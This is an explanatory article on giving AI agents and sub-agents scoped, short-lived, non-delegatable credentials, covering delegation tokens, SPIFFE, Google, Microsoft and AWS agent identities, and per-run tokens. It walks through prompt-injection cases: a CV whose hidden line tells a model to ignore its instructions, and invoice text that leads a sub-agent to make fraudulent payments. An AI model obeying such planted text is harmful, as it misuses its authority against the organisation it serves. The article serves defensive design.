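# Scoped, non-delegatable identities for AI agents and sub-agents

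## Identities, credentials and delegation among software agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may search a document store, query a database, send an email or make a payment. The services behind those tools check who is making a request before they respond, so an agent needs credentials, as an employee or an ordinary program does. Many agents also act as parent agents, starting other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of a task. The sub-agents need a source of credentials too.

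The quick way to give agents access is to lend them an existing login, either a person's own or a shared account made for programs. With a scoped identity, each agent instead has its own name, and its credentials cover only the actions, resources and conditions its work requires, which make up their scope. A credential is non-delegatable if its holder can neither pass it to others nor create further credentials from it.

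### Names, proofs, permissions and tasks

A principal is any person, organisation or program that can hold permissions and appear in a log as the author of an action. People use "identity" to mean at least four things about a principal: its identifier, credential, permissions or task. An identifier is a name, such as `invoice-agent`, and proves nothing because anyone can type it. A credential is what the principal presents to prove its identity or authority. Permissions are what an administrator allows the principal to do. The task is what someone wants done on this occasion.

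An agent's name, credential and permissions can be changed separately. An administrator can replace a stolen credential without changing the name or permissions, or cut the permissions without changing the credential. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group under the standards body OASIS, builds on this separation by using identity to establish who the agent is and policy to determine what it may do.

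Credentials usually don't specify the task an agent has been given. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a permission such as `email.send` doesn't include the recipient, the purpose or a record of who asked. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, attributes part of the difficulty to how people instruct agents. When a user clicks a button, a system can record a clear grant of intent, but an agent may get a scanned invoice and a voice command and have to infer what the user has authorised. It can therefore hold a genuine credential, stay within its permissions and still do something nobody wanted.

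Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization determines whether that principal may perform a particular action. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, this decision is based on the principal, the action, the resource, and conditions such as the time or the sensitivity of the data. Usually, an issuer creates and signs credentials, and a resource server, the service that holds the data or performs the action, checks them. When an agent works for a person, the system must authenticate both the agent software and the user, and capture what the user meant to delegate. The model's choice to call a tool doesn't establish who is making the request, what the user delegated, or whether the call is allowed. Surapani and colleagues treat that choice as a proposal that a component outside the model must allow or refuse.

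A token is a credential that a program sends with a request. The common kind is the bearer token, which belongs to OAuth, a widely used family of standards for giving a program limited access to another service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use, without demonstrating possession of a cryptographic key. A static API key, a fixed string that a service gives a developer, has the same weakness, because the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked machine that holds the same string. Proof of possession reduces this risk. The issuer binds the token to a private key, and the sender has to demonstrate that it holds that key, so a thief cannot use a copied token alone. This does not show that the model had a good reason for the call.

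A service account is an account made for a program, usually long-lived and with permissions set in advance. It suits a program that does the same few things every night. An agent chooses its tools at run time, reads text from outside and delegates subtasks, so whoever sets up its account has to guess what access it will need. They tend to grant too much, and the Coalition for Secure AI lists the broad standing rights that agents get "just in case" as a threat. Determining how much of this problem better-managed service accounts could fix would require comparing them with scoped agent identities.

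A workload identity is an identity that a running program obtains on the basis of an attestation, a signed statement about the software and its environment, rather than a stored secret. South gives the example of SPIFFE, a standard format for such identities, and SPIRE, the software that issues them. An agent receives a short-lived credential that the system replaces automatically, so nobody has to paste a key into a configuration file. But the method depends on control of the infrastructure, and an outside company cannot see the machine on which the agent runs. A resource server may also need to know on whose behalf the program is calling, which a workload identity does not establish.

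### Impersonation and delegation

The two ways for an agent to act for a person are usually called impersonation and delegation, as in the 2020 internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues). An agent that impersonates a person acts under that person's identity, and a service that receives its request cannot distinguish the two. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service treats it as acting for the person with some of the person's rights.

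The difference can come down to one field. Suppose that Ana, an analyst in accounts payable, asks an agent to read some invoices. An issuer could create a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.example.com",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example.com",
  "exp": 1791382200,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "scope": "view:invoices"
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `aud` the service that should accept the token, and `exp` the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The `sub` field holds the subject, the person whose authority the token conveys. That is an impersonation token, because it contains Ana's name and no other. A delegation token has one more field, `act`, for the actor:

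```json
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.example.com",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example.com",
  "exp": 1791382200,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "view:invoices"
}
```

A token that identifies both the user and the agent is an on-behalf-of token. The issuer can produce one through token exchange, a procedure for trading one token for another.

With the impersonation token, the invoice service can log only that `ana@example.com` read invoice 4471 at 14:02. The reader could have been Ana, her agent, or a thief with a copy of the token. With the delegation token, the log entry can name `invoice-agent` as the reader and Ana as the source of its authority. South reports that services today often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it, and calls this a "black hole for accountability and forensics".

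If the agent hands work to a sub-agent, the issuer can nest one `act` field inside another. The outermost field identifies the current actor and the nested fields identify earlier ones, so the token records a delegation chain, the sequence of principals through which the authority passed. Under the standard, the resource server must base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and the earlier actors are included only for information.

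The software company Red Hat published a demonstration of delegation between agents in which the sample tokens reverse the standard's order described above, with the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`. Software that reads logs using one convention would attribute actions to the wrong party if the tokens followed the other. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal for a standard, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications offer building blocks such as `act` but no consistent profile for using them across token types.

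Adding the agent's name to a token does not reduce the agent's authority. Both of Ana's tokens have the same scope, so the agent can do exactly as much with either. The standard allows impersonation to be limited in scope or time, or even to a single use. The danger arises when a developer takes the easy route and passes on the user's own token. Red Hat explains that an attacker who takes over the agent then gets everything the token allows, and that if the agent calls further agents, the whole chain appears under one name. Someone has to narrow the authority deliberately. This is called attenuation, and it means that a receiver of authority never holds more than the giver.

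The Coalition for Secure AI gives each agent two sets of permissions: its own and those it exercises on someone else's behalf. In Red Hat's demonstration, an action is allowed only if both the user and the agent have permission to perform it. Bob, a user with access to finance and administration, can open three of five test documents himself. He can open only two through an agent cleared for finance and engineering, because the agent is not cleared for the administration document.

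### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Instructing an agent with broad authority to use very little of it is poor protection against prompt injection. In this attack, the model treats text it received as material for its task as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

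His title makes a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Engineers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never runs user input as a command. A language model has no such division between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that came from the developer or from the CV. Training a model to favour the developer's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes an attack harder, but David C doubts that anything will remove the risk altogether. He suggests viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

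The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. It means a program that has some authority and is induced to use it by someone who lacks it. Hardy described a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the administrators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

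According to Hardy, the output code was correct when written but became wrong when the compiler received authority from a second source and had no way to keep the two authorities separate. Checking file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that designates a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

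An agent is in the same position as the compiler, but a stranger's email can also influence which action it takes. According to David C, the impact of a successful prompt injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He therefore recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Better instructions and training make an attack less likely to succeed, but what the attacker gains from a successful one depends on the agent's authority.

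### An invoice agent and its two sub-agents

This example extends the Coalition for Secure AI's invoice-processing agent, which reads invoices from a document store, checks them against purchase orders and makes small payments by itself. A sample policy caps each payment at 5,000 and restricts payments to approved suppliers. The example adds dollar figures, two named cost centres, a daily cap and sub-agents to the Coalition's version.

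The parent agent is allowed to read invoices for cost centres A and B, read purchase orders, and pay up to $5,000 per invoice and $20,000 per day. On one run, it has to pay a $1,200 invoice addressed to cost centre A. It starts a reader sub-agent to extract the supplier, amount and due date, and a payer sub-agent to make the payment. Suppose the developer gives both sub-agents the parent's own API key.

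| Sub-agent | What its task requires | What the parent's key allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read invoices for cost centre A | Read invoices for A and B, read purchase orders, pay up to $5,000 an invoice and $20,000 a day |
| Payer | Pay one invoice of $1,200 | The same |

A dishonest supplier now sends an invoice with hidden text stating that an earlier balance of $4,900 is overdue and must be paid at once. The reader's job is to read documents from outside, and it holds a key that can authorize payments. If the model follows this instruction, the payment service receives a valid key and an amount under $5,000. The supplier can repeat this and collect four payments, totaling $19,600, before the daily cap blocks the fifth. A list of approved suppliers would stop payments to strangers, but this supplier may well be on it.

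The payer also has excess authority, since it can read every invoice for cost centre B, which is unrelated to its task. The log records all three agents under one identity, so an investigator cannot tell from it whether the parent, the reader or the payer sent the money. Cancelling the key stops the fraud, but only by stopping all three agents.

Separate keys would not make the hidden line harmless. Surapani and colleagues describe how an attack can get around a division of labour. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and a message there calls for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the restriction to reading, and the sub-agent's credential is valid for the payment. In the earlier invoice example, a reader with no power to pay could still feed the false balance to the payer. If the payer's credential covers only a single payment of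 $1,200, however, a payment of $4,900 fails even if the payer's model accepts the false balance, and the attacker can divert at most $1,200.

Each deployment, meaning one installed agent with its code, model, configuration and environment, therefore needs its own identity. Each invocation, meaning one run of that agent on one task, needs its own short-lived credential. Each sub-agent also needs its own credential, with no more authority than its parent's credential.

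## Giving each deployment its own identity

A newly deployed invoice agent should receive a name that lasts as long as the deployment and a short-lived certificate or token to prove the name is its own. Administrators grant permissions to the name, and services record it in their logs. The issuer checks the running program before giving it the certificate or token.

Deciding what the name refers to is harder. It could refer to a piece of code, a model, a place on a cloud provider's machines, or one running copy of a program, and these change at different times.

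### From signed build to retirement

In the sequence the Coalition for Secure AI describes, an automated build system assembles and signs the agent's software. For agents that do riskier work, the Coalition also wants a signed manifest, a file listing the version, the signer and a hash of the code. The hash is a short string computed from the code, and it changes if the code does. A company's policy can require the manifest to list the model's identifier, version and provider too. Once the build is signed, the deployment software requests an identity and refers to the signed build in its request. The build itself should not contain credentials, since every copy would include them.

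The company also registers the agent under a named owner. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, treats two conditions as non-negotiable: every agent has a unique identity, and every agent has a liable owner who answers for what it does. The Coalition's registry holds identifiers and versions, the credentials each agent may use, its owner, its risk tier and whether it is active or revoked. A simplified entry for the invoice agent might look like this:

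```yaml
agent: invoice-agent
spiffe_id: spiffe://example.com/ns/agents/roles/invoice-agent
version: 2.3.0
owner: accounts-payable-systems@example.com
purpose: read invoices, match purchase orders, make small payments
risk_tier: high
state: active
```

A registry helps administrators find agents that nobody looks after any more. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, lists such "orphaned agents" among the most concerning risks, because they can keep broad permissions after their owners have moved on. Kalyanasundaram suggests building the registry on SCIM, an existing standard for managing accounts, which would let administrators search for every agent a team owns. The search would still miss unregistered agents, many of which run as browser extensions or plug-ins with broad permissions and no identity of their own.

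The `spiffe_id` in the entry is the Coalition's example of an identifier in the SPIFFE format. The first part, `example.com`, is the trust domain, meaning the set of systems whose identities an issuer vouches for. The rest is a path, which the organisation can arrange as it likes. Here the path places the agent in the group `agents` and gives it the role `invoice-agent`. To prove that the identifier is its own, the agent also needs an SVID, a certificate or token that contains the identifier and that the issuer has signed.

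SPIRE issues these documents roughly as follows:

1. An operator enters a rule on the SPIRE server. The rule assigns the invoice agent's identifier to any program that meets certain conditions, such as running in a particular part of the company's cluster from a software image with a particular hash.
2. A helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
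3. When the invoice agent starts, it asks the helper on its machine for an identity. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process made the request and compares the answer with the rule's conditions.
4. If they match, the agent receives a private key and a certificate that the server has signed.
5. Before the certificate expires, the helper obtains a new one.

The agent can then present its certificate to the document store, which checks the signature and reads the name. Because the certificate expires soon, a thief who copies it along with its key has little time to use them. The company also rotates credentials, replacing old ones with new ones, when something important changes. The Coalition suggests allowing the old credential a short grace period before revoking it, and logging the reason for the change and who authorised it. When the company retires the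 agent, it revokes the certificates and tokens, erases the private keys and marks the identity as retired, but keeps the logs for auditors.

### What attestation proves

Attestation gives a service evidence of which software is running and where, but some sources of that evidence are more reliable than others. SPIRE's helper relies on the operating system, so an attacker with full control of the machine could give it false answers. For agents that are both highly capable and highly risky, the Coalition recommends a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The agent's code runs inside this environment, which generates the agent's key pair and produces a signed statement linking the key to a measurement, a hash of what the environment has loaded. An attestation service checks the statement and issues a short-lived credential.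 If someone changes the code, the measurement changes and the check fails.

This can also catch a swapped model. In one threat on the Coalition's list, an attacker replaces the approved model file and the agent keeps running with the same credentials. If the company requires a model manifest, an attestation service can check the loaded model against it. If they don't match, the Coalition recommends immediately blocking the agent from high-impact actions and starting to revoke its identity.

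However, many agents use a model that runs on another company's servers. The program that the agent's operator can measure then contains only the model's name and the address to which it sends requests, so measuring it does not establish which model answered. The operator has to trust the model provider, unless the provider offers attestation of its own servers.

Even perfect attestation would not predict what the model will do. The reader sub-agent that follows a hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice would pass every check, because it is running the signed code with the approved model on the expected machine. Kalyanasundaram points out that an agent's behaviour depends on its data, so an agent with the same identity may attempt very different actions from one run to the next. The Coalition recommends repeating attestation while an agent runs, which would reveal a later change to the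 software but not a bad decision by unchanged software.

### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google's Agent Identity is an application of SPIFFE. When a customer deploys an agent with this feature, Google Cloud assigns it a SPIFFE identifier and a certificate that lasts 24 hours, and renews the certificate automatically. In March 2026 Google Cloud's *Workload identities* still marked agent identities as a preview. By November Google listed four services that supported them, including Cloud Run, its service for running containers, and its managed Kubernetes service. With placeholders for the company's own details, the invoice agent's identifier would look like this:

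```text
spiffe://<company's trust domain>/resources/aiplatform/
  <project and region>/reasoningEngines/invoice-agent
```

The path identifies the resource that hosts the agent, and an administrator grants permissions directly to that resource's identity. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes this as a new type of principal, separate from people and service accounts. Google says it differs from a service account in three ways: workloads do not share an agent identity by default, no other principal can impersonate it, and developers cannot create long-lived keys for it. An administrator can, by contrast, let another principal impersonate a Google service account by obtaining tokens in its name.

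Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a guide to its hosting service for agents, explains that by default a token fails outside the environment in which the agent runs. A developer can switch this protection off so that agents can share tokens, but Google strongly discourages that because it exposes the agent to credential theft. Even with the protection on, sub-agents running inside the same hosted instance would all share an identity, because the identity belongs to the instance, whatever framework the developer used to build the agent.

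Microsoft's Entra Agent ID adds agents to Entra, the company's directory of users and programs. An ordinary program's account in Entra is called a service principal. Agent identities use the same infrastructure but are a separate type of object, according to Microsoft's *Agent service principals*. Each must have a sponsor and generates audit entries specific to agents. A customer creates agent identities from a blueprint, a template for agents of one kind. Microsoft's *Agent blueprint* says that identities created from the same blueprint share its description, verified publisher, the roles it defines and its settings for what goes into their tokens.

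In Microsoft Entra, each agent identity has its own identifier and no password. Because some systems accept only user accounts, Microsoft's *Agent identities* describes an optional second account for the agent, which Entra pairs with exactly one agent identity. Microsoft's *How to plan agent identity architecture* recommends against using service principals or ordinary user accounts for agents. It lets the architect decide how many agent identities to create from each blueprint, so Entra doesn't determine how finely a company separates its agents.

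An ordinary service principal uses its own credentials, but an agent identity depends on its blueprint to get tokens. Guardz's *The Anatomy of Entra Agent ID*, a security vendor's explanation, describes the blueprint as holding the certificates or secrets that authenticate every identity made from it. If so, someone who steals the invoice blueprint's credentials could act as any of its invoice agents, because the agents would share those credentials despite having separate names, permissions and log entries. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) therefore treats who controls an agent identity as one of the first things to find out about it.

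Amazon Web Services (AWS) bases agent identity on roles, which are sets of permissions that a principal can assume to get temporary credentials. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* ranks customers' practice on five levels. At the lowest level, agents use shared API keys, and some roles serve both agents and people. At the second, each agent has a dedicated role. At the third, the customer uses AgentCore Identity, a central service that holds agents' workload identities, issues their tokens and stores the tokens they need for other services.

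One role per agent is therefore good practice on AWS, but the customer has to maintain it, because any principal that a role's trust policy permits can assume the role. AWS recommends organisation-wide rules to help prevent agents from assuming people's roles. It also warns against having an agent assume a user's role to work for that user, which amounts to impersonation.

| Provider | What one identity covers | Can several agents share it? | Can another principal act under it? |
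|---|---|---|---|
| Google | One hosted agent resource | Not by default | No, according to Google |
| Microsoft | One agent identity made from a blueprint | The architect decides how many identities to create | The blueprint obtains tokens for it |
| Amazon | One role for each agent, if the customer follows AWS's advice | Yes, though AWS advises against it | Yes, if the role's trust policy permits it |

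The Coalition uses "registry" to mean a record of agents, while Google's Agent Registry is a catalogue of the tools and destinations that agents can call. A customer who wants a list of agents and their owners therefore has to check which kind of registry it has.

US federal guidance is also moving towards separate identities. On 27 October 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles from NIST, the US standards institute. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not meet all ten principles.

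### When an agent remains the same agent

Suppose the company gives its invoice agent a new model, rewrites its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and adds a tool for emailing suppliers. The agent keeps its permissions if it still counts as the same agent; otherwise, somebody has to grant them again.

Google Cloud derives an agent's identity from the ID of the resource that hosts it, and a customer can create the identity first and add the code later. In Google's sample, the model's name and the instructions are part of the code, so the company could make all three changes as an update and keep the identity. If it instead deleted the agent and deployed a copy with the same display name, code and configuration, the copy would get a new identity and none of the old permissions. The old grants would stay in the company's policies, inactive, until someone removed them by hand.

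This rule prevents a replacement from silently inheriting a deleted agent's access, but a rewritten agent silently keeps the access granted to its earlier version. For example, if an administrator approved payments of up to $5,000 after testing one model, the approval would still apply after the agent was switched to a model that nobody had tested.

The Coalition's paper recommends a persistent identity that lasts for the agent's whole life. Elsewhere, it recommends an identity for each running instance, derived from an "agent card" that describes the code, configuration and policy. These recommendations conflict if changing the configuration produces a new card and therefore a new identity. They fit together better if the name stays fixed and the details go into claims, which are statements about the agent that accompany its identity. The Coalition does recommend recording code and model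 versions in this way. The log could then show `invoice-agent` running version 2.3.0 before the change and 2.4.0 after it, and the payment service could refuse any unapproved version.

Under this arrangement the company no longer has to settle whether the agent is "the same". It has to decide which changes require a new approval:

- **A new model** can change the agent's behaviour while its permissions stay the same, so the owner should test the agent again and sign a new manifest.
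- **A new tool** changes what the agent can reach, so someone should review its access.
- **A new system prompt** is easy to miss. If the agent loads its prompt from a database when it starts, the hash of its code does not change, and the manifest has to cover the prompt separately.

These reviews need to happen more often than reviews of employees' access. AWS warns that agents' permissions can drift much faster than people's as teams add tools and prompts, and that companies often review them only once a year, as they do for staff.

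NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from February 2026, asked what metadata is essential for identifying an agent. It also asked whether an agent's identity should persist or belong to a specific task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. A persistent name seems better for accountability, because an investigator looking at six months of payments needs to connect them to one deployment and one owner. The limits of each task can go into a separate short-lived credential.

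### One agent serving two customers

The Coalition offers three options for what one identity covers. A per-model identity belongs to a single version of a model, such as a fraud-detection model that several customers share. A per-function identity belongs to one capability in a shared system, so billing and customer support have different identities. A per-instance identity belongs to one running copy, and the Coalition suggests it for sensitive or regulated data.

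An accounting firm might run an invoice agent for both a bakery and a furniture maker. With a per-model identity, the agent has one name and one set of permissions for both clients. Per-function identities would separate reading invoices from paying them, but each would still cover both clients. With per-instance identities, the firm can run a copy for the bakery that has no permission to open the furniture maker's invoices. This is the safest of the three, but it gives the firm more copies to run and more identities to manage.

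The Coalition's sample SPIFFE identifier would not be enough for this, because it contains a role and no instance. Two copies of the invoice agent would have the same name. The firm could add the client and the copy to the path:

```text
spiffe://example.com/tenants/bakery/roles/invoice-agent/instance/01
```

The Coalition also wants each tenant, a customer whose data a shared system must keep apart from other customers' data, to have its own set of agent names and its own logs, which other tenants cannot query. An agent may carry authority from one tenant to another only if both have authorised it in a signed statement that lists the scope and duration. Microsoft's design has a similar separation. Semperis' *Understanding Microsoft Agent Identity Platform* explains that a blueprint has a separate principal in each tenant that uses it, so the bakery and the furniture maker would each have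 their own principal to govern.

An agent with a separate identity for each client can still mix their data in its memory. One of the Coalition's failure scenarios is an analytics agent that reuses one tenant's prompts and intermediate data in another tenant's work. If a single process keeps both clients' invoices in the model's context, it can present the bakery's valid credential while writing the furniture maker's figures into the bakery's report. The firm also has to separate the running copies and their stored data.

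### An agent under a developer's account

A coding agent that a developer starts on a laptop usually runs under the developer's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this as a common and convenient arrangement that lets the agent impersonate the developer and act with broad access. The arrangement also makes a central registry of agents hard to maintain and encourages people to leave long-lived keys in local files.

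Installing SPIFFE on the laptop would not by itself give the agent its own identity. If the issuer identifies programs by the account they run under, it can't distinguish the agent from anything else the developer runs. A developer with administrator rights could also alter the software that gathers the evidence for the issuer. NIST suggests running local agents inside a hardened harness (the program around the model that controls its tools) or in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. A container limits what the agent can access and gives the issuer something to identify other than the developer's account.

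Businesses have even less control when a customer gives a shopping agent their login. NIST notes that a business may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, is looking at ways to issue agents their own authenticators and link them to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

### Groups of agents with a shared account

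The Coalition's adoption plan begins with registering every agent and eliminating shared accounts. Yet the same paper includes a "crew" pattern, in which collaborating agents share a service-account identity. Their credential carries a claim identifying the group. The company keeps the keys in protected hardware and rotates them regularly.

These two recommendations conflict. A crew account might be tolerable for agents that start and stop together, handle the same low-risk data and need the same permissions, because an administrator then has only one account to manage. The Coalition accepts narrowly scoped service accounts for simple, low-risk agents. But if the invoice agents shared a crew account, the agent that reads invoices would again hold the payer's authority, and the log would attribute payments to the group. Protected hardware makes the key hard to copy, but the agent that reads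 invoices could use the key without copying it.

Google's permission system lets an administrator grant a role to every agent in a project while each agent keeps its own identity instead of sharing an account. Google suggests using these group grants for common needs such as logging and access to models, and granting access to sensitive data one agent at a time. The Coalition's group claim could also be used to manage agents as a group without a shared account if each agent's credential also contained that agent's own name.

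The issuer can give agents separate names only if it can tell them apart. If the parent, the reader and the payer all run inside one program, SPIRE's helper would detect a single process and give it a single identity. The company could deploy the reader and the payer as separate programs. If it keeps them together, it has to separate them through the narrower credentials they receive for each task, and through software outside the model that stops the reader from using the payer's credentials.

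## Giving each invocation its own credential

The invoice agent keeps the same name on every run, but it may work for Ana at 14:00 and for the finance director at 14:05. Its standing permissions have to cover every run that anyone might start, so on most runs it can do far more than it was asked to do.

### The user, the agent and the task

The authority an agent can use on one run, its effective authority, should stay within three limits at once:

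```text
effective authority = what the user may do
                      ∩ what the agent may do
                      ∩ what the task needs
```

The sign ∩ means intersection, so the agent may take an action only if all three limits permit it. Where the limits are amounts of money, the lowest applies. Suppose Ana may see only cost centre A and asks the agent to pay invoice 1041, which is for $1,200.

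| | Ana may | The agent may | The task needs | On this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Cost centre A | Cost centres A and B | Invoice 1041 (cost centre A) | Invoice 1041 |
| Read purchase orders | All | All | The order for invoice 1041 | That order |
| Pay | Up to $10,000, cost centre A | Up to $5,000 an invoice | Invoice 1041, at most $1,200 | Invoice 1041, at most $1,200 |
| Change suppliers' bank details | Yes | No | No | No |

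Each limit blocks something that the other two would let through. Without Ana's limit, she could ask the agent for cost centre B's invoices, which she can't open herself, making the agent a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. Without the agent's limit, she could tell it to change a supplier's bank details, which the company doesn't trust software to do. Without the task's limit, hidden text in an invoice could trigger a payment of $4,900, since Ana and the agent both have permission to make one.

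Red Hat's demonstration combined the user's permissions with the agent's. Surapani and colleagues say both are needed because a user may request something the operator prohibits, and an operator may install tools that a particular user has no right to use.

The intersection of permissions may not cover the whole task. If invoice 1041 were for $6,000, the agent's $5,000 cap would allow only part of the payment. The issuer should then refuse permission to pay any of it, because nobody asked for a partial payment. A scheduled run has no user waiting for the result, so the company can either leave out the user's limit or assign the run to someone whose permissions then apply.

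### From request to expiry

Token exchange already supplies most of the machinery for issuing a credential for one run. With Ana's request, it could go like this:

1. The program that hosts the agent starts a new run and gives it an identifier, `run-7f3a`.
2. The program sends the issuer the agent's certificate, Ana's login token, the name of the service it wants to call and the permissions it wants.
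3. The issuer checks the certificate and Ana's token and looks up what the agent and Ana may do. It compares the requested permissions with both, and with the company's rules for payment runs, and refuses a request that exceeds any of them.
4. The issuer signs a token for the payment service and sets it to expire in 15 minutes.
5. The program sends the token with the payment request. The payment service checks the signature, audience and expiry, then compares the invoice number and amount in the request with those in the token.
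6. At 14:15 the token expires, and the payment service rejects any later request that uses it.

The contents of the token would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.example.com",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "iat": 1791381600,
  "exp": 1791382500,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "task_id": "run-7f3a",
  "authorization_details": [
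    {
      "type": "invoice_payment",
      "actions": ["pay"],
      "identifier": "1041",
      "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "1200.00" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The `iat` field holds the time of issue, 900 seconds before the expiry time. Because `aud` contains only the payment service, the agent needs another token to read the invoice. This requires one more request to the issuer, but it prevents an attacker who controls the document store from taking the token the agent presents there and using it at the payment service.

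The model doesn't need to see any of these tokens. If the program around the model stores them and attaches them to requests, hidden text in an invoice can't make the model reveal one.

### Rich Authorization Requests

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short string such as `payments:write`. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticizes such a scope for covering every transfer, not just the one the user's task implies.

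*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) introduced the `authorization_details` field to express narrower permissions. The field holds a list of structured objects, each with a `type` that determines which other fields it may contain. The standard supplies common fields for locations, actions, kinds of data, individual resources and levels of privilege, and the designer of a service can add more, as the example above does with `max_amount`. In the standard's own example, a program requests permission to pay €123.50 to Merchant A, at a stated bank account. The issuer can show the user those details when asking for consent, and it must reject any object that has an unknown type or unknown fields.

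One object grants every combination of the values it lists, so it is easy to grant too much by accident. For example, an object that lists the actions `read` and `pay`, with the ledgers of cost centres A and B as its locations, allows payments from B. If the agent should read both ledgers but pay only from A, it needs two objects.

The standard also has no general way to compare two requests. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. An issuer therefore needs rules written for each service to decide whether a new request is narrower than an earlier grant. The same problem arises when a parent agent passes authority to a sub-agent.

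Rich Authorization Requests became a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in May 2023, so developers can build on a stable specification. Developers still depend on each service to define its authorization types and enforce them, since a payment service that ignores `max_amount` will pay any amount the agent requests.

### Transaction Tokens

The payment service may call other services, such as a ledger, a fraud check and a gateway to the bank. If it calls them under its own identity alone, the gateway has no evidence linking the instruction to Ana or invoice 1041. Forwarding the agent's token is no better, because the token's audience is the payment service.

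*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a separate token for these internal calls. The payment service presents the incoming token to a transaction token service, which checks it and signs a new one. The payment service sends the new token to the ledger, and each service that receives it passes it on unchanged.

A Transaction Token contains a unique transaction number, the principal for whom the transaction takes place, the internal service that requested the token, and the purpose. It should also contain the details that must not change during the transaction. The draft's example token records an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares and lasts 360 seconds. For Ana's payment, the fixed details would be the invoice number, the amount and the supplier's account. A compromised fraud check could not raise the amount without invalidating the token's signature.

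The transaction token service must not issue a token with a wider scope than the incoming token, and it must refuse to issue one if it can't determine the incoming scope. It may later replace a transaction token with a narrower one, but only before the original expires.

A Transaction Token doesn't prove who sent it, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid services from using it as such proof or as an ordinary access token. A thief inside the company's systems could also resend a copied token before it expires. A service can record transaction numbers and refuse repeats, but this becomes difficult when many copies of the service run without shared records. The token is valid only inside the company's trust domain, so the bank needs a different kind of credential.

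The base design has no field for the agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding one for the agent that acts and another for the person or system that set it to work, but no IETF working group has adopted that proposal. By late August 2026, according to the IETF's record, the working group for the main draft had reached consensus on Tulshibagwale and colleagues' revision of 30 July and planned to submit it in December to the IESG, the committee that approves internet standards. Until the IESG approves it, companies that adopt Transaction Tokens are building on a draft.

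### Two minutes of work, ninety days of validity

Suppose Ana's payment takes two minutes. Her agent's token lasts 15 minutes, so it is valid but unneeded for the other 13. An API key that the company replaces every 90 days is valid for 129,600 minutes.

| Credential | Valid for | Left over after a two-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction Token, as in the draft's example | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
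| Token for one run | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| API key | 90 days | 129,598 minutes |

The remainder for the key is almost 10,000 times the remainder for the token. This comparison overstates the difference a little, because the key serves many runs. But even if the agent did 100 two-minute tasks a day, one after another, it would need the key for only 200 of the day's 1,440 minutes. A thief who copied the key at a random point in its lifetime could use it for 45 days on average, unless someone noticed the theft and cancelled the key.

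Thirteen minutes is still plenty of time for an attacker, whose program can send a payment request in under a second. The short lifetime helps most against slower thefts, such as when someone finds the token in a log file the next day. Against a fast theft, the company relies on the invoice number, the $1,200 limit, and the payment service's refusal to pay the same invoice twice. Shortening the token's lifetime further would help somewhat, but a slow document store could then leave the agent without a valid token halfway through its task.

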